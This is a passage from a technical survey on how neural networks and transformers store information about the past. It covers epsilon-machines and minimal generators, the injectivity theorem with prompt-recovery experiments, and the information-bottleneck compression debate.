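*Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (Riechers, 2023) gives a test for this kind of redundancy. For any future sequence $w$, the column $T^{(w)}\mathbf{1}$ lists the probability of $w$ from each hidden state, and an observer with belief $\eta$ assigns $w$ the probability $\eta\,T^{(w)}\mathbf{1}$. Two beliefs therefore give identical forecasts when their difference is orthogonal to every such column. For the recorded coin, the two beliefs differ by (1, −1), which is orthogonal to every column because all the columns are multiples of (1, 1). For the Zero-One-Random process,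 the columns for the empty sequence, 0 and 00 are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1/2) and (0, 0, 1/2). These are linearly independent, so any difference between two beliefs changes some forecast.

The amount stored also depends on the observer's starting belief. If the observer of the three-state coin-tossing ring begins with no idea of its position, every toss leaves her belief at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which holds no information about the past. If she knows where the ring started, she can track its position by counting the 1s, since each 1 marks a move. In the long run her belief then holds $\log_2 3\approx1.585$ bits about the past, none of which she needs for prediction.

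When the machine has no such redundancy, its belief states correspond one to one with the groups of pasts that have identical futures. The recurrent beliefs are then the causal states, and the transient ones are the start-up states. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) describes how to get the epsilon-machine from a redundant machine with finitely many beliefs, by merging duplicate beliefs and discarding transient ones. Shai and colleagues accordingly expect transformers to represent beliefs over a minimal generator. Training data cannot distinguish machines that produce the same sequences.

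### Smaller models that generate but cannot predict

The epsilon-machine is the smallest predictor of a process, but a smaller machine may be able to generate it. Ruebeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fox that must predict a mouse's path and a mouse that only has to produce it. A generator must emit sequences with the right probabilities, but an observer need not be able to work out its state from them.

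Suppose each day is wet or dry and repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.51. A forecaster needs 1 bit, today's weather. A simulator can store less by selecting each night how it will generate tomorrow's weather. With probability 0.98 it will toss a fair coin, and with probability 0.02 it will copy today's weather, which together give the required 0.51. If it selects the coin, it can discard today's weather. Its state is "coin" 98% of the time, "wet tomorrow" 1% and "dry tomorrow" 1%, with an entropy of 0.161 bits.

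This design comes from the mathematician Wolfgang Löhr. It has a lower entropy than the epsilon-machine when the repeat probability is between 0.5 and about 0.614. Ruebeck and colleagues proved that it is never the smallest generator and constructed the one that is, which has two states. Their formulas give these values for the town:

| State entropy or shared information (bits) | Repeats with probability 0.9 | Repeats with probability 0.51 |
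|---|---|---|
| Information shared by past and future | 0.531 | 0.0003 |
| Smallest generator | 0.991 | 0.139 |
| Löhr's three-state generator | 1.522 | 0.161 |
| Smallest predictor (epsilon-machine) | 1 | 1 |

The entropy of the smallest generator, called the *generative complexity*, lies between the excess entropy and the statistical complexity. Gmeiner (2011), in *Equality conditions for internal entropies of certain classical and quantum models*, complains that the literature often wrongly presents the epsilon-machine as the smallest hidden Markov model of any kind. By Löhr's theorem, it is the smallest only among machines whose current state and next token determine the next state. Gmeiner also cites a result that if the smallest generator stores no more information than the past and future share, then neither does the epsilon-machine.

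A forecaster cannot save memory by adopting the simulator's state, because she can't observe its nightly decision. When the state is "wet tomorrow", it holds information about tomorrow that no record of past weather contains. Crutchfield and colleagues call this *oracular information*. For a model with state $R$ it is

$$\zeta = I[R;\overrightarrow{X}\mid\overleftarrow{X}].$$

The simulator's state also contains gauge information, $\varphi=H[R\mid\overleftarrow{X},\overrightarrow{X}]$, which concerns neither past nor future weather. If two wet days follow each other, even a complete record of the weather doesn't reveal whether the simulator copied the first day or tossed a coin. Crutchfield and colleagues prove that a model's state entropy is the sum of four parts,

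$$H[R]=\mathbf{E}+\chi+\zeta+\varphi,$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is the information shared by past and future and $\chi$ is the model's crypticity, which it shares with the past alone. In Löhr's generator for the town with repeat probability 0.51, these are about 0.0003, 0.020, 0.020 and 0.122 bits. A generator can also be wasteful. One of their machines for the Golden Mean process has a state entropy of 1.918 bits, a full bit above the statistical complexity. That machine amounts to two copies of a generator joined together, and which copy is running is a bit of gauge information.

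A forecaster who knows how the simulator works but sees only the weather must rely on beliefs about its state. After a wet day, she assigns probability 0.02 to "wet tomorrow", 0.98 to "coin" and 0 to "dry tomorrow". After a dry day, she assigns them 0, 0.98 and 0.02. The two beliefs are equally common, so she again needs 1 bit.

A trained network's activations normally depend only on the tokens it has read, so they contain no oracular information either. This is also true when a language model writes text, because the network computes the probabilities for each token before that token is drawn at random. A network that stores more information than the generative complexity may therefore still be a minimal predictor. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) gives an extreme case, a two-state machine whose minimal predictor has infinitely many possible beliefs. These beliefs form a Cantor set,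 which is what remains of a line segment after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

### Entropy, number of states and number of dimensions

Among predictors, minimising entropy and minimising the number of states give the same machine. *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes* (2018) finds that the epsilon-machine has the least memory by every measure in the Rényi family, which includes Shannon entropy and the logarithm of the number of states. For generators, the two goals can conflict. Löhr's machine for the town has more states than the epsilon-machine but can have less entropy. Models that store their state in a quantum system can be smaller than the epsilon-machine, but for some processes no such model is smallest by every measure.

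Neural networks store vectors, so the number of dimensions matters too. The Cantor-set process has infinitely many beliefs, but each is specified by one number, the probability of the first hidden state. The seven beliefs of the Zero-One-Random process lie in a triangle and need two coordinates. In general, a belief over $N$ hidden states needs at most $N-1$ coordinates.

Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, show how to find the smallest dimension. They take the dimension of the space spanned by all the beliefs that some past can produce, and subtract the dimension of the subspace of directions that affect no future, which they call the *inert history*. The beliefs of the recorded coin span two dimensions, one of which is inert, so the minimum is one. The minimum for the Zero-One-Random process is three, one more than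 the number of coordinates, because the dimension includes the overall scale of the vector.

A model can always reach this minimum if its vectors may have negative entries, but then they can't be read as probabilities. A quantum memory can sometimes go lower, but no lower than the square root of the minimum. Riechers and Elliott give an example with four symbols in which two quantum dimensions replace four ordinary ones. They also warn that "dimension" has several meanings here. The quantum states in this example still span four dimensions when written as ordinary vectors, so a network that represents them linearly needs four dimensions. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports training experiments in which networks adopted the lowest-dimensional geometry.

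The number of dimensions is a poor guide to surplus information, however. A network could store the last ten tosses of a fair coin as the binary digits of one number, which would put 10 bits of surplus in a single dimension. It could also give each of the seven Zero-One-Random beliefs its own direction. That would use far more dimensions than necessary but store nothing that prediction doesn't need.

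### What to settle before calling a representation non-minimal

- The process. A researcher needs its true probabilities and needs to know whether the sequences have a beginning.
- The target, which may be the next token, a fixed number of tokens or the entire future.
- The activations that count as the representation. They could be one layer's vector at one position, all the layers there, or everything the model can still look up.
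- The competitors. For a network that sees only past tokens, these are other predictors, and any belief state in the comparison should come from a machine without redundant states.
- The resource, in bits, states or dimensions.
- The increase in loss, if any, that still counts as predicting equally well.

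## Mathematical results on why training need not merge equivalent pasts

All refinements of the causal states have the same loss, so a network that already predicts optimally cannot lower its loss by discarding its surplus information. But training starts from random weights and changes them by *gradient descent*, which takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. These steps could still discard surplus information while the network learns to predict.

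### Unread information receives no correction

Take a very small network that forecasts the weather in the town where each day repeats the last with probability 0.9. Let $x$ be 1 if today is wet and −1 if it is dry, and let $y$ record yesterday's weather in the same way. The network computes the log-odds of a wet day tomorrow as

$$z = wx + v\,(c\,y).$$

The weight $c$ writes yesterday's weather into an activation, and the weight $v$ reads it from there. Yesterday's weather is surplus, so the best forecast has $w=\ln 9\approx 2.2$ and $vc=0$. The gradients on the two weights are

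$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}=c\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c}=v\,g,$$

where $g$ is the average product of the forecast's error and $y$.

As $v$ approaches zero, the gradient on $c$ vanishes, however large $c$ is. If the steps are tiny, these formulas also keep $c^2-v^2$ constant throughout training. A network that starts with $c=1$ and $v=0.1$ therefore ends with $v=0$ and $c\approx0.995$. Its forecasts are then as good as possible, but its activation still holds yesterday's weather at almost full strength. If the network starts with $c=0.1$ and $v=1$ instead, $c$ goes to zero and the activation no longer holds yesterday's weather. Minimizing the loss only requires the product of $c$ and $v$ to reach zero, and the starting weights determine which of the two does.

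The same reasoning applies to any activation in a larger network. If moving the activation in some direction changes nothing the network computes later, the loss has zero slope in that direction, so gradient descent does not correct what the weights contribute in that direction.

A language model's final map turns a few thousand numbers into tens of thousands of token probabilities, so few directions in its last layer have no effect on the output. Some surplus information about the past therefore affects the predictions, but the added loss shrinks with the square of that effect. In the town example, letting yesterday's weather shift the log-odds by 0.01 adds only about 0.0000065 bits a day to the loss. Training can remove even that by making the predictions depend less on the surplus, while the model still stores just as much of it.

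### Residual connections and re-readable context

A transformer also has many ways to carry old content forward. The residual stream keeps it by default, and attention adds content from every earlier position, because attention weights are exponentials divided by their sum and are therefore never exactly zero. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) bound an early token's influence on the final vector by a sum over all the routes between them. At each layer, a route either stays at its position or moves to a later one. With three attention layers, a token ten positions back has 66 routes to the last position, while the last token has only one. Some of these routes may carry almost nothing, but to erase the old token completely, the network would have to make all their contributions cancel.

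Attention can even lead training to preserve surplus information about the past. In the Even Process, where 1s come in pairs, a past that ends in a 0 and a past that ends in a complete pair belong to the same causal state. A recurrent network could update that state symbol by symbol and discard which of the two occurred. A transformer might instead recompute its state at each position by counting the 1s since the last 0, which requires the earlier positions to retain where the 0s were. The loss at later positions would then produce a gradient that preserves this information. This is an inference from the architecture, but it is consistent with the point by Teoh and colleagues that nothing inherent in a transformer favours states it could update from one token to the next.

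### What weight decay, noise and limited width could change

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the two-weight forecaster, it shrinks $c$ even after $v$ has reached zero. If each step removes one part in 100,000, 37% of $c$ remains after 100,000 steps. In a large network, weight decay probably removes less of the surplus, because a weight that helps store surplus information often helps store needed information too, and minimizing the loss then keeps that weight from decaying away.

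Random variation between training examples has a similar effect. Developers estimate each gradient from a small batch of data, so $g$ fluctuates even when its average is zero. One step of size $\eta$ multiplies $c^2-v^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2g^2$. With one day per batch and $\eta=0.01$, $c$ would fall from 0.995 to roughly 0.64 over 100,000 steps. With 1,000 independent days per batch, $c^2$ would fall by less than 0.1%. This suggests that small batches and long training favour compact representations, though how far the result applies to networks with billions of weights is a guess.

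A narrow vector can still store information that prediction doesn't need, because a single number can hold it in its digits. Limited width should matter once noise or rounding blurs those digits, because the vector can then hold only a limited number of distinguishable values, which surplus and needed information must share.

Some networks do come close to merging equivalent inputs. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 three-token inputs. Each input contained an arbitrary identifying number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of shape. The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle", and did not depend on the number or the exact shade. Early in training, the last-layer vectors reflected shared colours and shapes. After up to 10,000 passes through the data, the larger models moved towards *neural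 collapse*, in which all inputs with the same label share one vector and the eight vectors are equally far apart. The effect was generally strongest near the output, and earlier layers could keep other structure.

These labels are certain, so a model can always lower its loss a little by raising the correct label's log-odds. That probably explains why the pressure on the representation didn't die out the way it does in the weather forecaster. Zhao and colleagues argue that language models are in much the same situation, because a long context almost never appears in the training text with two different continuations. But a model would have to train on the same text many times to push its loss towards zero in this way.

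Pretrained language models show no such collapse. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped the hidden states of 14 models by the actual next token. Differences between contexts within these groups accounted for 79–91% of the variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. Much of this variance may be necessary, however, because two contexts with the same next token are not necessarily equivalent pasts. For example, "the" and "my" can both precede "dog" but still call for different forecasts. Abrahao also proves, for categories of two tokens, that states must stay spread out if the context helps determine which of the two comes next. He finds that weight decay penalises a category of tokens in proportion to the number of distinct tokens it contains, so it doesn't specifically target information that prediction doesn't need.

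### The injectivity theorem

A function is *injective* if it sends different inputs to different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models almost surely have this property. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final-layer vector at the last token of a prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. The theorem makes four assumptions:

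- Every component is *real-analytic*, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. Attention qualifies, as do the usual normalisation and smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU.
- The initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so no exact value has positive probability.
- The vocabulary and the maximum context length $K$ are finite.
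- Training consists of a finite number $T$ of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one over the random initialisation, every pair of prompts of at most $K$ tokens satisfies

$$s\neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T)\neq r(s';\theta_T).$$

The proof begins with two different prompts and the squared distance between their vectors,

$$d(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2 .$$

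Sums, products, quotients (where the denominator isn't zero) and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so $d$ is an analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, like a curve on a plane. So if even one parameter setting separates the two prompts, $d$ is zero only on a set of volume zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that give two different prompts different final vectors. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, they turn off the rest of the network so that the final vector is just the token's embedding plus its position signal, and choose embeddings and signals that differ. If the prompts first differ at an earlier position, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to that position and copy the token there. Because such parameters exist, random initial parameters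 separate the pair with probability one. The parameters that fail to separate a given pair therefore have volume zero, and so does the union of these sets over the finitely many pairs, so random initial parameters separate all pairs at once with probability one.

It remains to show that training can't steer the parameters into the bad set. A gradient step is the map

$$\phi(\theta)=\theta-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

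This map is also analytic, and outside a set of volume zero it is locally invertible, so it can't map a region of parameter space that has volume to one that has none. The parameters therefore still have a density after each step, and still avoid the bad set with probability one. The argument also covers training on batches, however they are chosen. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends it to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

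In the weather forecaster, the theorem means that a randomly drawn $c$ is not exactly zero and that finitely many training steps can shrink it without making it exactly zero. The theorem holds for a network with random weights as well as for a trained one, so it has little to do with learning. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend it from hidden states to output probabilities. Under this extension, two equivalent pasts almost surely receive slightly different forecasts, so a trained transformer is almost never an exactly optimal predictor of a process that has equivalent pasts.

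The exceptions that Nikolaou and colleagues also list include deliberately giving two tokens the same embedding, which makes prompts that differ only by swapping those tokens collide. Von Strauss says the proof doesn't cover several common practices, including gradient clipping and low-precision training. He also excludes ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for every negative input, because it isn't analytic and a whole region of parameter values can produce the same zero.

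Because of rounding, some prompts must share the same vector once prompts are long enough. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each vector and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At 16 bits per number, a vector has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values, while each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by about $2^{17}$. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than vectors. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and the calculation doesn't show whether any two texts that people would write share a vector.

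### Searching for collisions and recovering prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection of text, and compared the last-token vectors in about five billion pairs. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. In a second test, they took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest to others, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

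Neither test focuses on equivalent pasts. The first uses randomly sampled texts, which usually differ in many words and require different predictions. The prompts in the second differ in their last token, which the residual stream carries directly into the vector. A more demanding test would compare prompts that end with the same tokens but differ much earlier, and that have the same distribution of continuations.

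The same paper introduces an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt exactly from a model's hidden states. It needs the model and the vectors at *every* position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then fixes this token and repeats the search at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour.

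Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2. It adjusts a continuous vector and converts it to a token only at the end. The search recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% in a separate run with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most of its errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. In the paper's comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts.

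These recoveries are weaker evidence of surplus than they may appear, because at each position the algorithm already knows the earlier tokens and has to identify only the current one. Its success therefore doesn't show that a vector retains old text in recoverable form. The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work.

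### From exact to graded minimality

An exactly minimal representation would assign the same vector to all pasts in a causal state. The theorem shows that this almost never happens in transformers, trained or untrained, so testing a model for exact minimality reveals nothing specific to that model. It is more useful to measure how far apart the model places equivalent pasts and whether the difference persists under noise.

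Suppose two equally likely, equivalent pasts have vectors a distance $D$ apart, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each coordinate. The best possible decoder identifies the past correctly with probability $\Phi(D/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 98% when $D=4\sigma$ but only 52% when $D=0.1\sigma$, barely better than guessing. Without noise, the representation holds one bit of surplus at either distance. A natural scale for $D$ is the distance between the vectors of pasts that need different forecasts, since the network has to keep those apart.

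Von Strauss makes the tolerance to noise precise. He defines the *margin* $m$ of a set of prompts as the smallest distance between any two of their vectors, and proves that all the vectors stay distinct under any disturbance that moves each by less than $m/2$. A disturbance larger than that can push the closest pair onto the same point. If one rounds each of a vector's $n$ coordinates to the nearest multiple of $\delta$, the vector moves by at most $\sqrt{n}\,\delta/2$, so rounding cannot cause a collision when

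$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

He then measured Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts. No two vectors were identical at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after he rounded them to 8 bits. When he rounded them to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts had identical vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights rather than the vectors, and a model with low-precision weights can still produce high-precision activations.

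Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked the distance from each prompt's vector to its nearest neighbour. The lowest percentile of these distances, divided by the average vector length, stayed at about 0.2, with no systematic drift from its initial value. So training did not noticeably pull the most similar prompts together. But the prompts were ordinary texts, and this measurement can't show whether training pulled together the ones with equivalent futures.

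### Prompts that nearly merge

The distance between the final vectors of different sequences can become very small in practice. Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. They prove that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the distance between vectors for strings of repeated 1s approached the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

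*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that requires position signals to be bounded but not to fade. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$, the same for prompts of every length, such that changing at most a fraction $\delta$ of a prompt's tokens while keeping the last token fixed changes the output probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$. In the paper's experiments, changing one symbol in a string of 190 zeros did not change the next token predicted by any of the tested models.

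Injectivity allows this because it requires only that the representations of different prompts be more than zero distance apart. These representations draw together because the prompts look alike, whether or not they have the same future. For example, if a prompt asks how many 1s a string contains, the correct answer is different for a string with 50 than for one with 51. Pasten and colleagues show that no single transformer of the kind they study can learn to continue both an endless string of zeros and a string in which single 1s appear after ever longer runs of zeros. When representations nearly merge, the model can therefore lose information it needs for prediction, while equivalent pasts with very different wording may stay far apart.

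Two ordinary sentences that differ in one token can also produce hidden states that are close together. *TIDE* (2026) measures this in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. For some pairs of tokens, the distance between the hidden states stays small until the last few layers, and for numbers it can stay small in those layers too.

### Invertible but hard to read

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) distinguishes three senses in which a model might be invertible. In the strictest, every possible output vector corresponds to exactly one input, which is not true of language models. In the second, the inputs in a given finite collection all have different outputs, which is almost always true. In the third, someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computation, which Badger sets at about 24 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

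To test the third sense, he froze each model and trained a decoder to reconstruct a 512-token text from the final vector at its last token. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right for a small transformer trained on next-token prediction and 4.7% for an untrained transformer. It got 33.5% right for a transformer trained to reproduce its input, so it could recover much more when the vector held the text in a suitable form. For a pretrained Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder got 5.3% right on 512-token texts and 34.8% on 16-token texts.

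The theorem implies that the vectors from both the trained and untrained transformers almost surely determine the whole text, but the decoder could recover little of the text from either. Practical probes may therefore be unable to recover most of the surplus information that injectivity guarantees. However, Badger's score counts exact tokens, so a vector could score badly even if the topic or the author's tone were easy to recover from it.

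## Measurements of whether layers compress their input during training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that ordinary training discards surplus information even though the loss does not reward doing so. They trained small networks with no penalty on stored information and concluded that the layers became approximate minimal sufficient statistics of the input. Other researchers soon disputed both the measurements and their interpretation.

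### The information bottleneck and the information plane

The argument builds on the *information bottleneck*, a method that Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the quantity to predict and $T$ the representation. For a sequence model, $X$ would be the past and $Y$ the future. In most of the experiments below, $X$ is an image or a string of bits and $Y$ is a label. The method looks for the representation that minimises

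$$I(X;T)-\beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the information the representation holds about the input, and the second is the information it holds about the target. $\beta$ sets how much memory a bit of prediction is worth. In the weather town, today's entry scores $1-0.53\beta$ and the seven-day diary scores $3.81-0.53\beta$, so today's entry has the lower, and so better, score for every value of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is below about 1.9, an empty record scores better than both. As $\beta$ grows very large, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient statistic.

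The *information plane* plots $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves during training. If the layer is a fixed function of the input and has finite entropy, then $I(X;T)=H[T]$. A sufficient layer that moves left without moving down is therefore losing surplus information.

### A fitting phase and a compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a task with a known sufficient statistic. Each input was a pattern of 12 bits, one per point on a sphere, and the label depended only on properties that stay the same when the sphere rotates. The 4,096 possible patterns fall into 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another. Knowing the group is enough to predict the label, and the group contains at most 6 of the input's 12 bits, so at least half of the input's information is not needed to predict the label.

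The networks had up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2. Their activation function was tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's activation fell into. They repeated the experiment with 50 sets of starting weights and training examples.

During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of further passes, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase, they lost information about the input. Layers trained on 85% of the patterns mostly kept gaining information about the label during this phase, while those trained on only 5% lost information about the label too.

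They attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches. After about 350 passes, the average gradient became small relative to its variation between batches, so the weights drifted almost at random among settings with low error. They argued that this drift favours representations that hold little information about the input, and that the resulting compression largely explains why deep networks work well on new examples.

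### Compression depends on the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the compression phase with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and used 100 bins to cover the larger range. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the networks still generalised well. Conversely, tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed their input while overfitting.

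Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness between batches causes the compression. They removed that randomness by computing each gradient from the whole dataset, and tanh networks trained this way compressed about as much as those trained on batches. They concluded that the measured compression came mainly from tanh activations piling up near −1 and 1 as the weights grew.

A fall in a layer's information about irrelevant inputs can also suggest that a network is discarding surplus. In another experiment, a linear network was trained on 100 inputs, 70 of which had no bearing on the answer. The hidden layer's information about those 70 inputs rose at first and then fell while the network was still learning the task, although its total information about the input did not fall. Noise of a fixed size was added when calculating the information, to keep the values finite, but not when running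 the network. The fall therefore means that the irrelevant inputs' signal became weak relative to that noise. As in the two-weight weather forecaster, training can shrink such a signal without removing it.

### Why the measured information can fall when the true information does not

The tanh function gives different outputs for different inputs. A tanh network with a finite set of possible inputs therefore almost surely gives each input its own activation vector, much as the injectivity theorem establishes for transformers. The true value of $I(X;T)$ then equals the entropy of the input throughout training, or 12 bits in the sphere task. For continuous inputs, it is normally infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the rises and falls reported in earlier studies must be estimation errors.

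To study how activations cluster, Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single tanh neuron with added noise on four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The same neuron without the noise shows how binning can mislead. The first three inputs have one label and the last has the other. During training, the weight $w$ grows and the bias settles near $-2.3w$, so the activation is roughly $\tanh(w(x-2.3))$. If the four inputs are equally likely, applying Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 30 bins to this formula gives the following values:

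| Weight | Activations for inputs −3, −1, 1, 3 | Measured information (bits) | True information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.053, −0.033, −0.013, 0.007 | 0.811 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.485, −0.319, −0.129, 0.070 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.99995, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | almost −1, almost −1, −0.999, 0.970 | 0.811 | 2 |

The measured information rises and then falls, although the four activations differ from one another in every row. At a weight of 3, the binned activation contains exactly the 0.811 bits of the label and looks like a minimal sufficient statistic. The actual activation still identifies the input, so it holds 1.19 bits of surplus. The measurement also depends on the number of bins. At a weight of 1, using 30,000 bins instead of 30 brings it back to 2 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same effect in the original network, where the measured information approached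 a constant 12 bits as they made the bins smaller.

The fall in measured information about the input reflects a real change in the activations, because inputs with the same label move closer together. Goldfeld and colleagues studied this clustering by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. The noise makes the information finite and allows it to change. A small amount of noise hardly affected accuracy, and a network that classified handwritten digits made about 50 errors with or without it. In the noisy tanh network on the sphere task, information about the input fell as the clusters tightened. Keeping the weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented both the clustering and the fall, and accuracy was 98% instead of 97%.

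Inputs can also cluster without becoming hard to tell apart. In a digit classifier without added noise, Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative. Nearly all of the 10,000 test images had a unique pattern of signs in every layer throughout training. Yet in the last two layers, images of the same digit had moved closer together than images of different digits. The representations therefore became more minimal in the graded sense, which compares distances with a noise level, but hardly at all in the exact sense.

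### Networks whose information can be measured exactly

Computers round numbers, so some information is really lost. In the last row of the table, the first two activations differ by about five billionths, and 32-bit arithmetic would round both to −1. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, made this loss large enough to measure by rounding activations coarsely during training. Later layers received only the rounded values, so the bins were part of the network rather than added afterwards.

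The sphere task has 4,096 inputs, few enough to run them all and compute the information exactly. The output layer compressed its input in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in tanh networks did, and none did in ReLU networks. Networks with many neurons per layer lost no information even at low precision. Compression can therefore occur without measurement error, but training does not generally produce it, so both sides of the dispute were partly right.

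Researchers cannot run every possible natural image through a network, and the limited sample causes another error. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 joint patterns, and twenty have about a million. If 1,000 images each produce a different pattern, the usual estimate is $\log_2 1000\approx10$ bits, however much information the layer really holds. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, calculate that 10,000 images are enough for reliable estimates in layers of up to about ten on-off neurons. They argue that many earlier studies, including some with discrete activations, used layers that were too wide.

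They trained 375 networks with on-off hidden neurons on the sphere task and three image datasets, and mainly measured the narrow layers. Some compression appeared in every group of experiments, and in most, the final information was at least 25% below its peak. One digit classifier with 96.8% accuracy ended with slightly more than $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits in its last hidden layer, which suggests that the layer had nearly collapsed to one pattern per digit. That layer was close to minimal for the label. But on-off neurons force a network to discard fine differences, and a ten-way label requires far less information than the future of a text.

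### Compression and generalisation

Nothnagel and Geiger also compared the information in a layer with the network's accuracy on new examples, across different strengths of weight decay. In 12 of 19 comparisons, accuracy was significantly higher when the layer held more information, though two of these 12 came from layers too wide for reliable estimates. Four comparisons showed the opposite, and three showed no significant relation. One explanation they give is that a layer can compress its input by losing either irrelevant information or information it needs. Too much weight decay can make a layer lose information it needs.

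An earlier study, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), adjusted the bins to the range of the activations and found compression even with activation functions that don't saturate. Only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation. Like Nothnagel and Geiger, it found that penalising large weights can increase compression, although their effect was less clear on two of the image datasets. The studies also found that a network can generalise well without compressing its hidden layers, and those that measured the output layer separately found the most consistent compression there. There is less reason to expect such compression in a language model's last vector, which has thousands of coordinates, than in a classifier's output layer, which has room for little besides the label.

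*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examines compression of a network's weights instead of its activations. They train the network on growing portions of the data and, at each stage, count the bits needed to encode the next portion's labels using the network's current predictions. They then sum these counts and subtract the number of bits needed to encode all the labels using the fully trained network's predictions. The difference, called *prequential regret*, is small when a network learns the task from few examples. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with generalisation error exceeded 0.9.

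Yang and colleagues connect this measure to the information bottleneck. When a network learns its encoder $\phi$ from training inputs $X^m$, the information in their representations $Z^m$ satisfies

$$I(X^m;Z^m)\le I(X^m;Z^m\mid\phi)+I(X^m;\phi).$$

The length of a description of the weights provably limits how much the encoder depends on the training inputs (the second term), but not how much information a given encoder passes on (the first term). For example, an encoder that copies its input has a very short description but discards nothing. A strong link between simple weights and generalisation is therefore not evidence that the network's representations are minimal.

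### A generalised bottleneck that measures something else

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, report compression phases in ReLU networks, in image classifiers up to 110 layers deep and in BERT, a transformer that they trained further to classify news headlines. The standard measure showed little or no compression in most of these cases. Their version replaces $I(X;T)$ with a quantity proportional to

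$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\frac{I(X_j;Q)+I(X_{\setminus j};Q)}{2},$$

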